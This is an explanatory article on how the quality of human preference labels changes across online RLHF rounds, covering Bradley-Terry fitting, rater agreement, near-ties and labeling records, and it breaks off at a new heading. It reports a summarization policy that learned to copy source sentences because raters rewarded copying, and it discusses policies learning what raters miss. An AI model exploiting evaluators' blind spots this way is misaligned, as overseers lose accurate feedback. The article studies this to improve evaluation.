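# How the difficulty of human judgment shifts as the policy being judged improves

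## How online human feedback works and how its quality is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write down what makes an output good but people can recognize a good one, as with a helpful answer or a readable summary. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and is now one of several stages in training a language model. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer can often replace human judgment, but much of what people ask of a language model cannot be checked this way. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), covers the use of automatic checks.

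The *policy* is the AI system being trained. *Raters* judge its outputs, and a *preference label* records which of two outputs a rater judged better. In *online human feedback*, raters judge outputs from the current policy in each round of training, so their earlier judgments shape the outputs they judge later. If the training works, the outputs get better, but the judgments may not stay as good.

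### One feedback round

A *feedback round* starts with two outputs for the same request. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical version from the AI company Anthropic. The rater typed a request into a chat window, read two answers, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. Each conversation produced about four comparisons. Raters could also mark how strong their preference was. The team dropped the comparisons marked as weakest and weighted the rest equally.

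Next, engineers train a *reward model* on the labels. This is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for each request and answer pair. Training adjusts the model until the answers that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

The policy then trains against the reward model by answering a large set of requests. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward higher-scoring answers. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. Raters take no part in this step, which covers far more requests than they did. Bai and colleagues had about 140,000 comparisons from raters and ran this step on roughly half a million requests, most of them written by a language model.

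The updated policy then generates the next pairs of responses in the chat window. Bai and colleagues repeated this about once a week for five weeks and collected 22,000 further comparisons on helpfulness.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, engineers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs A and B have scores rA and rB, then

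P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the average of −log P over those choices. A pair adds only 0.13 to the sum being averaged if the model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the other, but 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. Fitting therefore mainly corrects the scores of pairs the model ranks wrongly.

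The model assumes that every output has one fixed score for a given request, that all raters share that score, and that the chance of a rater choosing one output over another depends only on the difference between their scores. It follows that if raters usually prefer A to B and B to C, they must usually prefer A to C. Real raters fit these assumptions loosely. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, identical content received ratings spanning the whole scale.

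If raters choose A over B 60% of the time, the formula gives a fitted gap of about 0.4. The gap is the same whether the two answers are almost equally good or A is plainly better and the raters were careless, and we can't tell which from the labels alone.

### Why laboratories collect labels in rounds

The alternative is to collect a fixed dataset of labels once, usually on the starting policy's outputs, fit one reward model to it, and train against that model to the end. This is simpler, and according to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most RLHF pipelines still work this way.

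A reward model is reliable only near the outputs in its training data, and training moves the policy away from them. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CharacterFlywheel*, which covers fifteen versions of Meta's social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on labels up to September 2024 predicted the raters' choices on 72.5% of pairs from the September batch, but on only 56% to 58% of pairs from the October, November and December batches, where chance is 50%. Those pairs came from finished conversations. When raters chatted with the model live, the same reward model's accuracy fell from 61% to between 50% and 51%. A later reward model, also trained on the December labels, reached 74% on December's finished conversations. Users' conversations also changed between batches, so the policy's movement may not explain the whole drop, but the drop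 was large and each new batch of labels reversed it.

For *Llama 2* (2023), an earlier language model, Meta's team collected labels in weekly batches. Before each round of tuning, they gathered new labels on the latest version of the model, because they expected the reward model's accuracy to decay quickly otherwise. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a similar schedule in commercial labeling, where a typical contract involves weekly deliveries over about six weeks.

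Collecting labels in rounds usually produces a better policy, though it depends on the task. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, compared policies trained with and without rounds, using 60,000 labels each. Raters preferred the online version's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a happy or a vividly descriptive style, they preferred the online version 50% and 52% of the time. Bai and colleagues trained one policy on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on the same number in an even mixture of early and later ones. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

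Collecting labels in rounds is also a compromise. Ziegler and colleagues first collected them almost continuously while the policy trained, and found quality control very hard because by the time they spotted a poor rater, the reward model had already been trained on some of that person's labels. They recommended collecting labels in batches in future work.

Continuous collection has since become attractive again because it can need fewer labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) updated the policy after every 64 comparisons and picked the pairs their reward model was least certain about. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched what a fixed dataset achieved with 200,000. However, they simulated the human raters with a large reward model that made choices with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Its scoring was fixed and not subject to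 fatigue, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge under the same conditions.

### Accuracy, agreement and false positives

A *gold label* is the best available answer to whether an output is correct, or which of two outputs is better. It comes from a slower or stronger method than ordinary rating, such as having an expert review the output with plenty of time or having researchers plant an error in it. A rater's *accuracy* is the share of their judgments that match the gold labels.

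The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. It should be measured separately because high accuracy can hide it. If 95 of 100 outputs are correct, a rater who accepts everything is 95% accurate but has a false positive rate of 100%. Raters can miss even simple errors. For example, Bai and colleagues noticed that their raters often preferred answers with broken web links.

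Gold labels are expensive, so teams often report *agreement* instead, which is how often raters match. Raw agreement overstates how reliable raters are, since two people who guess will match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two raters. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label, and divides the result by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Fleiss' kappa makes the same kind of correction for larger groups, using the whole group's label frequencies to calculate chance. The correction can be large. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, two people sorted outputs into five categories and matched on 68% of them, for a kappa of 0.54, which implies that they would have matched on about 30% by chance alone.

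Raters can have a perfect kappa and still be wrong about every answer. This would happen if three raters checked four answers to medical questions and all trusted the confident ones, when the correct answers happened to be short and hedged and the wrong ones long and confident.

| Answer | Gold label | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hedged) | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong |
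| 2 (confident) | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| 3 (hedged) | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4 (confident) | wrong | correct | correct | correct |

The three raters agree 100% of the time. Cohen's kappa for any two of them and Fleiss' kappa for all three are both 1, but their accuracy is zero and their false positive rate is 100%.

Agreement between raters sets an upper limit on their average accuracy but no lower limit, since they can agree on a wrong answer. If two raters disagree about a pair that has a right answer, one of them is wrong, so a disagreement rate of d means an average error rate of at least d/2. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the raters agreed on only about 63% of some 320 pairs. If every pair had a right answer, the average accuracy of the two groups was at most about 81%.

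Tests of reward models have the same weakness. Developers normally hold back some labels and count how often the reward model predicts them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that if the held-back labels come from the same raters, the test will not reveal a bias that those raters share. Careless labels can also hide a real improvement. Nie and colleagues had three raters judge each pair and tested a reward model before and after training it on the pairs where all three agreed. Its score stayed at 59% against one randomly chosen rater's labels, but rose from 67% to 71% on held-back pairs with unanimous labels. Unanimous labels can still be wrong, though, and they favor easy pairs.

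### Three reasons why judgments might get worse

Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on labels from three stages of the project. It predicted the raters' choices in 74% of pairs from the earliest policy, 70% from an improved version and 67% from the policies of the weekly rounds. They took this decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. A growing share of *near-ties*, pairs in which raters have little or no preference, would lower the model's accuracy in this way. But they also reported that the group of raters had changed during the project, probably for the better. The figures also measure how predictable the raters were, not how often they were right.

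Raters' judgments can get worse because the material gets harder, the raters change, or the policy learns what raters miss. An *anchor set*, a fixed set of outputs that raters judge again in every round, can help tell these causes apart.

| Source of the decline | Verdicts on the anchor set | Judgments of new outputs | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The material gets harder | Stay the same | Accuracy falls and raters disagree more | More time, expert raters, AI assistance |
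| The raters change | Shift | Shift in the same direction, on easy outputs too | Retraining, rotation, regular checks |
| The policy learns what raters miss | Stay the same | Raters still agree, but the false positive rate rises | Gold labels on a sample, instructions that target the missed errors |

*Rater drift* is a change in how the same raters judge the same outputs, and the public may show something similar. On Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models, the average model's rating rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) finds that visitors still voted "both are bad" about as often at the end of that period (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). For any given pair of unchanged models, the share of these votes rose steadily. Because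 even unchanged models receive new questions, a strict anchor set repeats the same outputs word for word.

A policy can learn to exploit a shortcut that its raters take, as Ziegler and colleagues' work on summarization illustrates. After training on 60,000 labels, their policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying. They suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences because this was a fast way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The copied summaries were in fact mostly accurate (26 of 30 and 29 of 30 in the researchers' own check), but the raters had also rewarded copying, which the researchers had not intended and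 failed to catch during training.

An anchor set would not have caught it either. It exposes changes in the raters, but their verdicts on it stay the same whether the new outputs are harder to judge or the policy has found a blind spot in the raters' judgment. Telling these two cases apart requires gold labels on new outputs, which show whether the raters' errors are scattered or all lean the same way. These labels become more expensive as the policy improves, because the person or system supplying them must judge the outputs better than the raters do.

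## Why labels get noisier when the two outputs are close in quality

As a policy improves, the two outputs in a pair tend to come closer in quality. Suppose an early policy gives a useless answer half the time. If it answers each request twice, half of the pairs contain one useless answer and one decent one, and almost any rater will pick the decent one. Once the policy fails only 10% of the time, such pairs make up 18% of the total, and when it fails 2% of the time, they make up 4%. Most of the other pairs then contain two decent answers that differ in small ways.

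In the Bradley-Terry model, the difficulty of the choice depends only on the gap between the two outputs' scores, so high quality alone doesn't make it harder. Labels get noisier as that gap shrinks, even if the raters judge as well as before.

### Agreement between raters whose skill never changes

Let p be the chance that a rater picks the better of two outputs. Two raters who judge independently agree if both pick the better output, which has probability p², or if both pick the worse one, which has probability (1 − p)². Their expected agreement is

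p² + (1 − p)² = 0.5 + 2(p − 0.5)².

Agreement falls toward 50% faster than p does, because its margin over 50% is proportional to the square of p's margin. If p's margin halves, agreement's margin falls to a quarter of what it was.

The number of labels needed to tell which output is better grows just as quickly. With n independent labels, the share that favors the better output has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A common rule asks for p to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which gives

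n ≈ 3.84 · p(1 − p)/(p − 0.5)².

| Reward gap | Chance of picking the better output (p) | Agreement between two raters | Cohen's kappa | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 0.58 | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.21 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 56% | 51% | 0.02 | 244 |

The kappa column assumes that the better output appears first in half of the pairs. Adding a few raters per pair barely helps at the smallest quality gap. A majority vote of three raters picks the better output 59% of the time, compared with 56% for one rater.

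The raters in the bottom row are exactly as skilled as those in the top row. Halving the gap between the outputs is enough to lower agreement from 79% to 61%. A team that saw this drop over several feedback rounds might suspect fatigue or careless new raters, but falling agreement alone does not show that the raters got worse.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser note in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) that doubling the noise in raters' choices has the same effect as halving the quality gap between the outputs. More labels of the same kind would therefore not show whether the raters had become noisier or the outputs had become closer in quality. An anchor set can help, because its gaps stay fixed.

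### How many labels a small improvement requires

The label counts in the table are low estimates. With that many labels, the test finds the better output only about half the time, because the observed share is as likely to fall below p as above it. The formula is also crude for small samples, since three raters flipping coins would be unanimous in a quarter of cases. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) uses n ≈ 2.63/(p − 0.5)², which gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The three gaps in the table would then require 18, 49 and 680 labels.

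The same formula applies when developers check whether a new policy beats the previous one. If raters prefer the new policy 60% of the time, developers need 263 labels. At 55% they need about 1,050, and at 52% they need about 6,600. As improvements shrink from round to round, they soon become too expensive to confirm.

Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Arena, each with at least 200 votes after removing ties. Separating the typical pair took only 26 votes, but six of the 34 had win rates within 10 percentage points of even, and the median pair among those six needed 506. On BigCodeArena, a similar site where users can run the code the models write, 41% of the comparisons were this close. Lee stresses that an inconclusive result doesn't show that two models are equal, because the test may have had too few votes.

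All of these counts assume that raters make independent errors. Lee calculates that at a win rate of 55%, a correlation of 0.001 among all the labels would raise the number needed from 1,051 to more than 10,000. Past a certain point, extra labels from raters with the same habits add little new information.

### Evidence that closeness drives agreement

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) measured how agreement depends on which systems raters compare. The researchers hired five experts to judge long, referenced answers to research questions, mostly in computer science, from six AI systems. An expert read three answers to the same question, which took 45 to 50 minutes, and ranked them, with ties allowed. Two experts ranked each set, and they split the rankings into 600 pairs. The researchers also compared the experts' choices with those of an automatic evaluator,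 a language model that scored the answers for content and citations.

| Systems compared | Agreement between experts | Agreement between experts and the automatic evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The two best, which were close in quality | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| A high-, a middle- and a low-ranked system | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The highest- and the lowest-ranked system | 73.1% | 83.7% |

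The same pool of experts judged the pairs in every row, so a change in raters can't explain the differences. But the individual percentages are rough, because 600 pairs across 15 combinations of systems leave about 40 for each. The comparison is also slightly circular, since the researchers used the experts' own rankings to decide which systems were close.

These figures depend heavily on how the researchers counted ties. They counted it as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. Under a more lenient rule, overall agreement rose from 55.0% to 82.9%. The 55% therefore can't be interpreted using the Bradley-Terry table, where raters have only two options and chance agreement is 50%.

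Raters almost always agree when the gap in quality is wide. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people chose which of two captions fitted its image better. Many of the captions differed greatly in quality, and two raters agreed on average on 95% of the comparisons, with a kappa of 0.85.

If close pairs produce noisy labels, raters should also contradict themselves when they judge the same close pair twice. The formula for agreement between two raters also gives the chance that one rater makes the same choice twice, if the two choices are independent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They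 preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases overall. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

The difference is in the direction the model predicts, but the sample was small. With 46 "much better" pairs and 29 "slightly better" ones, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +37 percentage points. The study does show that two outputs can be close in quality without looking alike, since people changed their minds about which answer they preferred even though the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially in content.

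Other data on raters' behavior supports this. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the typical rater in PRISM gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they judged. Some of these differences may be justified, since the prompts weren't identical. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that raters who went back and forth between two responses at least twice while reading, a sign of indecision, were more likely to disagree with other raters. Rereading by itself was associated with higher agreement.

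### What a tie tells us

Many labeling tools let raters declare a tie. Whether they do may depend more on the request than on how close the two policies are in quality. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of votes from Arena in which 30% to 40% of the comparisons were draws. A language model rated 3,000 of the requests for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest requests and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' overall ratings had almost no effect on the likelihood of a draw.

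This fits the Bradley-Terry model if we distinguish the quality of a policy from the quality of a single output. A strong model and a weak model can both name the capital of France, so their answers will tie. But Lee found that ties are concentrated among models with nearly even win rates, which is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' result. The two studies measured closeness differently, which may explain some of the conflict.

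Raters also differ in how readily they call a tie. In a study of aesthetic judgments, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and people who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. Some may have called ties to avoid hard choices, and others because they didn't see the difference.

### How training uses near-ties

The simplest way to handle near-ties is to discard them, as Bai and colleagues did with their weakest preferences. The evaluation of the memory-aware reward model went further, keeping only the 291 strong preferences from 673 judgments in which people preferred one answer. The model predicted 72.8% of these choices correctly, but that figure doesn't measure its accuracy on close pairs. Llama 2's developers tested close pairs and found their reward model much less accurate on them. Discarding near-ties also becomes a bigger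 problem as the policy improves, because they make up a growing share of what raters see and what the reward model has to score.

A near-tie can still teach the reward model which differences don't matter. If raters see no difference in quality between a plain answer and the same answer in bullet points, the two should get similar scores. A reward model that never trains on such pairs may give the bulleted version a much higher score, and the policy will then learn to use bullet points everywhere.

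One way to include this information is to add ties to the Bradley-Terry model. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces several such extensions to the 1960s and 1970s. In Rao and Kupper's version from 1967, the chance that a rater prefers A is

1/(1 + k · exp(−(rA − rB))),

and the chance of preferring B has the same form with the scores swapped. The remaining probability goes to a tie. With k = 1 there are no ties, and a larger k makes them more common. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes a reward model for generated video trained with ties and k = 5. In Rao and Kupper's formula, this value means that two equally good outputs tie two-thirds of the time, and outputs with a gap of 2 tie 38% of the time. The developers found that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model often gave tied videos clearly different scores, while the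 version with ties kept their scores close together.

Soft labels do something similar without a separate tie category. If three of five raters prefer A, the training target is 0.6 instead of 1, and the loss is smallest when the model gives A a 60% chance. A tie becomes a target of 0.5, which the model matches by giving both outputs the same score. With a single label and a target of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, so training pushes them apart even if the rater barely had a preference. Conflicting labels on similar pairs counteract this, but only if there are enough of them.

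Developers can also use the preference strength that raters record. They subtract a margin from the reward gap before computing the loss, and they make the margin larger for "much better" than for "slightly better", so that strong preferences lead to larger gaps. This makes sense only if the recorded strengths are meaningful. Khorasani and colleagues checked this on HelpSteer3, a public set of human preference labels. They set aside one rater's label at a time and looked at pairs on which the other raters all favored the same output. The remaining rater agreed with the others 96.4% of the time when their preferences were weak, and every time when their preferences were moderate or strong. These rates are high partly because the test left out pairs on which the other raters disagreed.

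Khorasani and colleagues then combined margins with an estimate of how noisy each request was. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. Their policy beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 65% of comparisons, and one trained with the same margins but a constant noise scale in 58%. A reward model judged these comparisons, so it's unclear how much of this gain people would notice.

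### Do small-margin pairs help or hurt?

Two studies of DPO disagree about which pairs are most useful. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided a public dataset into three groups by the difference between the two outputs' ratings, and trained a policy on 5,000 pairs from each. The pairs with the largest differences gave the best policy and those with the smallest gave the worst. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rated outputs from 0 to 9 and found that pairs 2 or 3 points apart worked best. Training on these pairs raised the average score across several benchmarks by 1.3 points compared with pairs rated 1 point apart, and by 5.4 points compared with pairs rated at least 4 points apart, so small differences were better than large ones.

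This may be partly because He and colleagues started with a policy that already followed instructions well, so it probably had little left to learn from seeing a good answer next to a bad one. They also found that the quality of the preferred output mattered more than the margin. Training on pairs whose preferred output scored at least 8 gave results 9.4 points higher than training on pairs where it scored 6 or less. If the starting policy is part of the reason, close pairs of good outputs become more useful as training progresses, even as raters find them harder to label.

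The training method matters too. DPO raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, but when the two are nearly the same, it can lower the probability of both, because a change that suppresses one also suppresses the other. Pang and colleagues avoided this by using DPO only on the easier pairs and training the policy to imitate just the preferred output on the hardest tenth or so. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a policy's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate adjusted for length rose from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. When they treated half of the pairs as hard, the AlpacaEval figure dropped to 3.8%.

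Imitation works well when two outputs are close in quality because a wrong label does little harm. If both outputs are good, the policy learns from a good example whichever one the rater chose. But DPO trains the policy away from the rejected output, even if that output was the better one.

Language models supplied the ratings in both studies. A model may rank two close outputs consistently where people would split evenly, and its ranking may be wrong. The results show how training responds to small margins, but not how useful human labels on such pairs are.

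### When a near-tie hides a difference that matters

If two outputs are equally good, either label is acceptable and the noise does little harm beyond the cost of collecting the label. This is nearly true of small differences too, because raters make the most mistakes on the closest pairs but each mistake loses little reward. The expected loss is the chance of picking the worse output times the reward gap, which comes to 0.24 for a gap of 2, 0.27 for a gap of 1 and only 0.11 for a gap of 0.25.

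This calculation assumes that the raters' scores capture everything that matters. Suppose two answers about a medicine are identical except that one gives ten times the correct dose. Raters who don't check the dose will split about evenly, and the fitted gap will be close to zero although the real difference is enormous. Collecting more labels from the same raters would only produce the same tie. Finding the error requires a gold label, and it is sensible to use gold labels for near-ties on subjects where mistakes are dangerous.

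An even split can also hide strong, opposing preferences. Under the ordinary instructions in the memory study, people preferred the answer that used their memories 38.7% of the time and the one without them 41.9% of the time. That is almost a tie, but many of the individual choices were "much better". Hwang and colleagues found something similar among their experts, some of whom cared most about relevance while others gave much more weight to citations. Asking the same people again helps to distinguish opposing preferences from indecision, because raters with firm preferences will repeat their choices and undecided raters often won't. A reward model that gives each output a single score can't represent opposing preferences, so it will treat both answers as equally good for everyone.

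Small differences can also add up over many rounds. If each round raises the policy's score by 0.25 on every request, raters comparing it with its predecessor will prefer the new version only 56% of the time, and confirming the improvement takes about 680 labels. After ten rounds the total gap is 2.5, so raters would prefer the latest version to the original 92% of the time, and about 15 labels would be enough. Small declines add up in the same way, so comparing the policy with a much older version can reveal a decline that no comparison between neighboring rounds would detect.

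## What labeling records show from the first training round to the last

If the two outputs in a pair become closer in quality as the policy improves, raters should report more near-ties in later rounds, and their choices should become harder to predict. Few published records cover labeling throughout training in enough detail to check this, and the most detailed ones date from 2022 to 2024. These records support the first prediction better than the second, and in one experiment, agreement between raters rose during training.

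### Near-ties became more common

The largest record comes from *Llama 2*, whose developers collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Raters wrote a request, read answers from two variants of the model, and marked the one they chose as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Over the 14 weeks, the share of near-ties rose and the share of strong preferences fell. The developers call the rise dramatic and attribute both changes to the improvement in the policy.

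This is what the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but other things changed over the same weeks. The developers had asked raters to start with simple requests and move on to more complex ones. A reward model's scores for sampled answers to each batch's requests fell from batch to batch, which suggests that the requests did get harder. The average example, including the earlier conversation, grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The team had deliberately collected more long conversations, but the average number of turns was 4.4 in the first batch and 4.3 in the last. Individual answers grew from 159 to 259 tokens, so longer answers probably explain much of the increase. The number of raters also grew, and weekly output rose from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356.

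Tang and colleagues found that draws on Arena were most common on the easiest requests, although harder requests could produce near-ties if both answers fail. If the same holds here, harder requests would have reduced the share of near-ties, so the two answers must have converged more than the record shows.

The raters' habits are another possible cause. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* allows a rough check, using 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed. For a given pair, the share of ties changed by −0.09 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.22. At the top of the 95% interval, ties would rise by only about one point in 14 weeks. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 points a month. Llama 2's raters had no such option, and some of those who disliked both answers may have chosen "unsure". If all of them did, a rise at Arena's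 rate would add 5 or 6 points over the same period. Arena's voters are volunteers, so these rates may not apply to Llama 2's raters, but they suggest that habits alone wouldn't produce a dramatic rise.

The next generation of the model doesn't help separate these causes, because its developers again made the requests more complex as the policy improved. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new preference labels on the latest models. The developers trained only on pairs that raters had marked "significantly better" or "better" and discarded the rest, so growth in near-ties appears only as a growing share of discarded labels.

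### Are later labels harder to predict?

A reward model's accuracy on new labels depends heavily on how strong the raters' preferences are. The Llama 2 paper reports accuracy by preference strength for a helpfulness reward model trained without a margin term in its loss.

| Raters' preference | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% |
| Better | 66.9% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% |
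| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% |
| All pairs | 62.5% |

The test set contained 1,000 comparisons from each batch, so these figures average over the whole project and don't show a trend. Combined with the growth in near-ties, though, they imply that accuracy fell over time. Suppose the four categories made up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of an early batch, and the reverse in a late one. With the accuracies in the table, the reward model would be right on 69% of the early batch and 61% of the late one. Accuracy would fall by 8 points even though neither the reward model nor the raters had become worse at judging a given kind of pair.

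An accuracy of 54.5% is barely above chance, but the reward model may not have been able to do much better. If raters choose the better of two close outputs 56% of the time, even a model that always identifies the better output will match only 56% of their labels. The developers would have needed several raters to judge the same close pairs to find out how near the reward model was to this limit.

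Bai and colleagues did find a decline in their reward model's accuracy, from 74% for the earliest policy to 70% for an improved version and 67% for the online rounds. They also looked at pairs in which both outputs scored above some threshold, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They gave three reasons why this might happen:

- Telling sophisticated answers apart may require more ability.
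- The training data contain few very good answers, so the reward model has had little chance to learn what distinguishes them.
- Two answers that both score highly will usually have similar scores.

Similar scores alone could account for a large drop. Suppose outputs have scores spread evenly between 0 and 4, and raters choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities. A reward model that scored every output exactly right would correctly predict 75% of the choices between random pairs, but only 58% when both outputs score above 3, because their scores then differ by at most 1.

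The shortage of good examples explains less of the difference between the three stages. The final reward model trained on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the earliest policy, 52,000 from the improved version and 22,000 from the online rounds. The lack of data might help explain why accuracy was lowest for the online rounds, but the improved version supplied the most comparisons, and the reward model was still 4 points less accurate on them than on those from the earliest policy. Smaller score gaps between the paired responses could explain the whole decline. In the Bradley-Terry model, an accuracy of 74% corresponds to a gap of about 1.05 and 67% to 0.71, so the typical gap would have had to shrink by a third.

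The task also differed between stages. The data from the earliest policy included 42,000 comparisons from red-teaming, in which raters try to provoke harmful answers and pick the more harmful one, while the online rounds included none. If the 74% covers both kinds of comparison, some of the decline comes from the change of task. However, the 67% excludes the comparisons with the weakest preferences, which Bai and colleagues had already removed, so accuracy on everything the raters saw was probably lower.

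The most useful later record is from Nie and colleagues, who ran a similar test on Meta's social chat model. They took the December 2024 reward model, which had been trained on all the labels up to then, and measured its accuracy on four batches collected since September.

| Test of the final reward model | First stage | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 74% | 70% | 67% | – |
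| Nie and colleagues, finished conversations | 74% | 74% | 75% | 74% |
| Nie and colleagues, live conversations | 64% | 63% | 65% | 67% |

Here the labels did not become less predictable. This also held for the reward models that Nie and colleagues had trained along the way. Right after training on its newest batch, each one predicted between 72% and 74% of that batch's choices in finished conversations. The low accuracies in the first section therefore came from out-of-date reward models.

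Accuracy may have held up because of how the team built its pairs. The alternative answers came from a pool of policies or from a model following expert-written prompts to rewrite the response, so the answers in a pair need not get closer even as the policy improves a great deal. The team also removed pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, because the reward model could have used those differences as an easy clue. Three months may also have been too short for much to change. Before the product's launch, raters had preferred each new version to its predecessor only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, so single rounds made little difference to what they saw.

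Predictable labels can still be wrong, and Meta's raters were judging how engaging an answer was, a question that may have no gold label.

### The raters changed too

When Bai and colleagues reviewed their first raters, about 20 people had produced around 80% of the data, so one person joining or leaving could shift the labels. They chose which raters to keep based on the quality of the conversations each person wrote, not the accuracy of their labels. Other raters joined later through a second platform.

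Raters and researchers agreed 63% of the time, but the team measured this only on a sample from before the online rounds, so it can't show whether the changes helped. The sample may also have been unusually hard, since the reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, although it had learned from the raters' labels. This can happen because a reward model averages over many raters, so it doesn't reproduce all of their individual mistakes.

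At both Anthropic and Meta, raters wrote the requests and judged the answers, so changes in the requests are hard to separate from changes in the policy. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition and suspected that people who had done the task many times moved on to more esoteric conversations. If so, a reward model would face stranger material in later rounds because the raters had become more experienced, even if the policy had stayed the same, a problem that an anchor set avoids.

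The raters may also have come to expect more. When Bai and colleagues compared several early models, the scores were closer together than in a similar experiment they had run earlier. They thought the main reason was a change in how the models generated text, but they also mentioned that the raters had by then spent most of their time with better models.

The Arena votes are much stronger evidence of rising expectations. Fourteen pairs of unchanged models received many votes in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. Part of the rise came from individual visitors becoming stricter. Across votes by the same visitor on the same pair at least a month apart, the share rose by 2.3 points a month. Among first-time visitors, it rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival, probably because they had used better models elsewhere.

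These figures have some weaknesses. The researchers identified visitors by network address, so one "visitor" may be several people sharing a connection. Visitors also wrote new requests each time, and the public data describe the requests only by language, length and tags such as "complexity". Adjusting for the tags barely changed the trend. On easy, single-turn requests in English, it was still 1.3 points a month.

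Visitors' choices between two answers were much more stable. Among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the share that went to the stronger model showed no trend, and the 95% interval for its total change over seven months ran from −1.9 to +1.9 points. The share had fallen in 2023, but the site had few voters and few models then. Rising expectations therefore changed whether people found an answer acceptable but had little effect on which one they preferred, so they probably don't explain Anthropic's decline, which concerned choices between two answers. They could still affect preference strengths, because a rater needs an internal standard for "significantly better".

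The labeling instructions can also change. Nie and colleagues kept theirs nearly constant and believed this was why labels from different months worked well together in training. But they revised the instructions when version 12 of the model used far too many emojis. A reward model can't distinguish the effect of a new instruction from a change in taste.

### Agreement can rise as the policy improves

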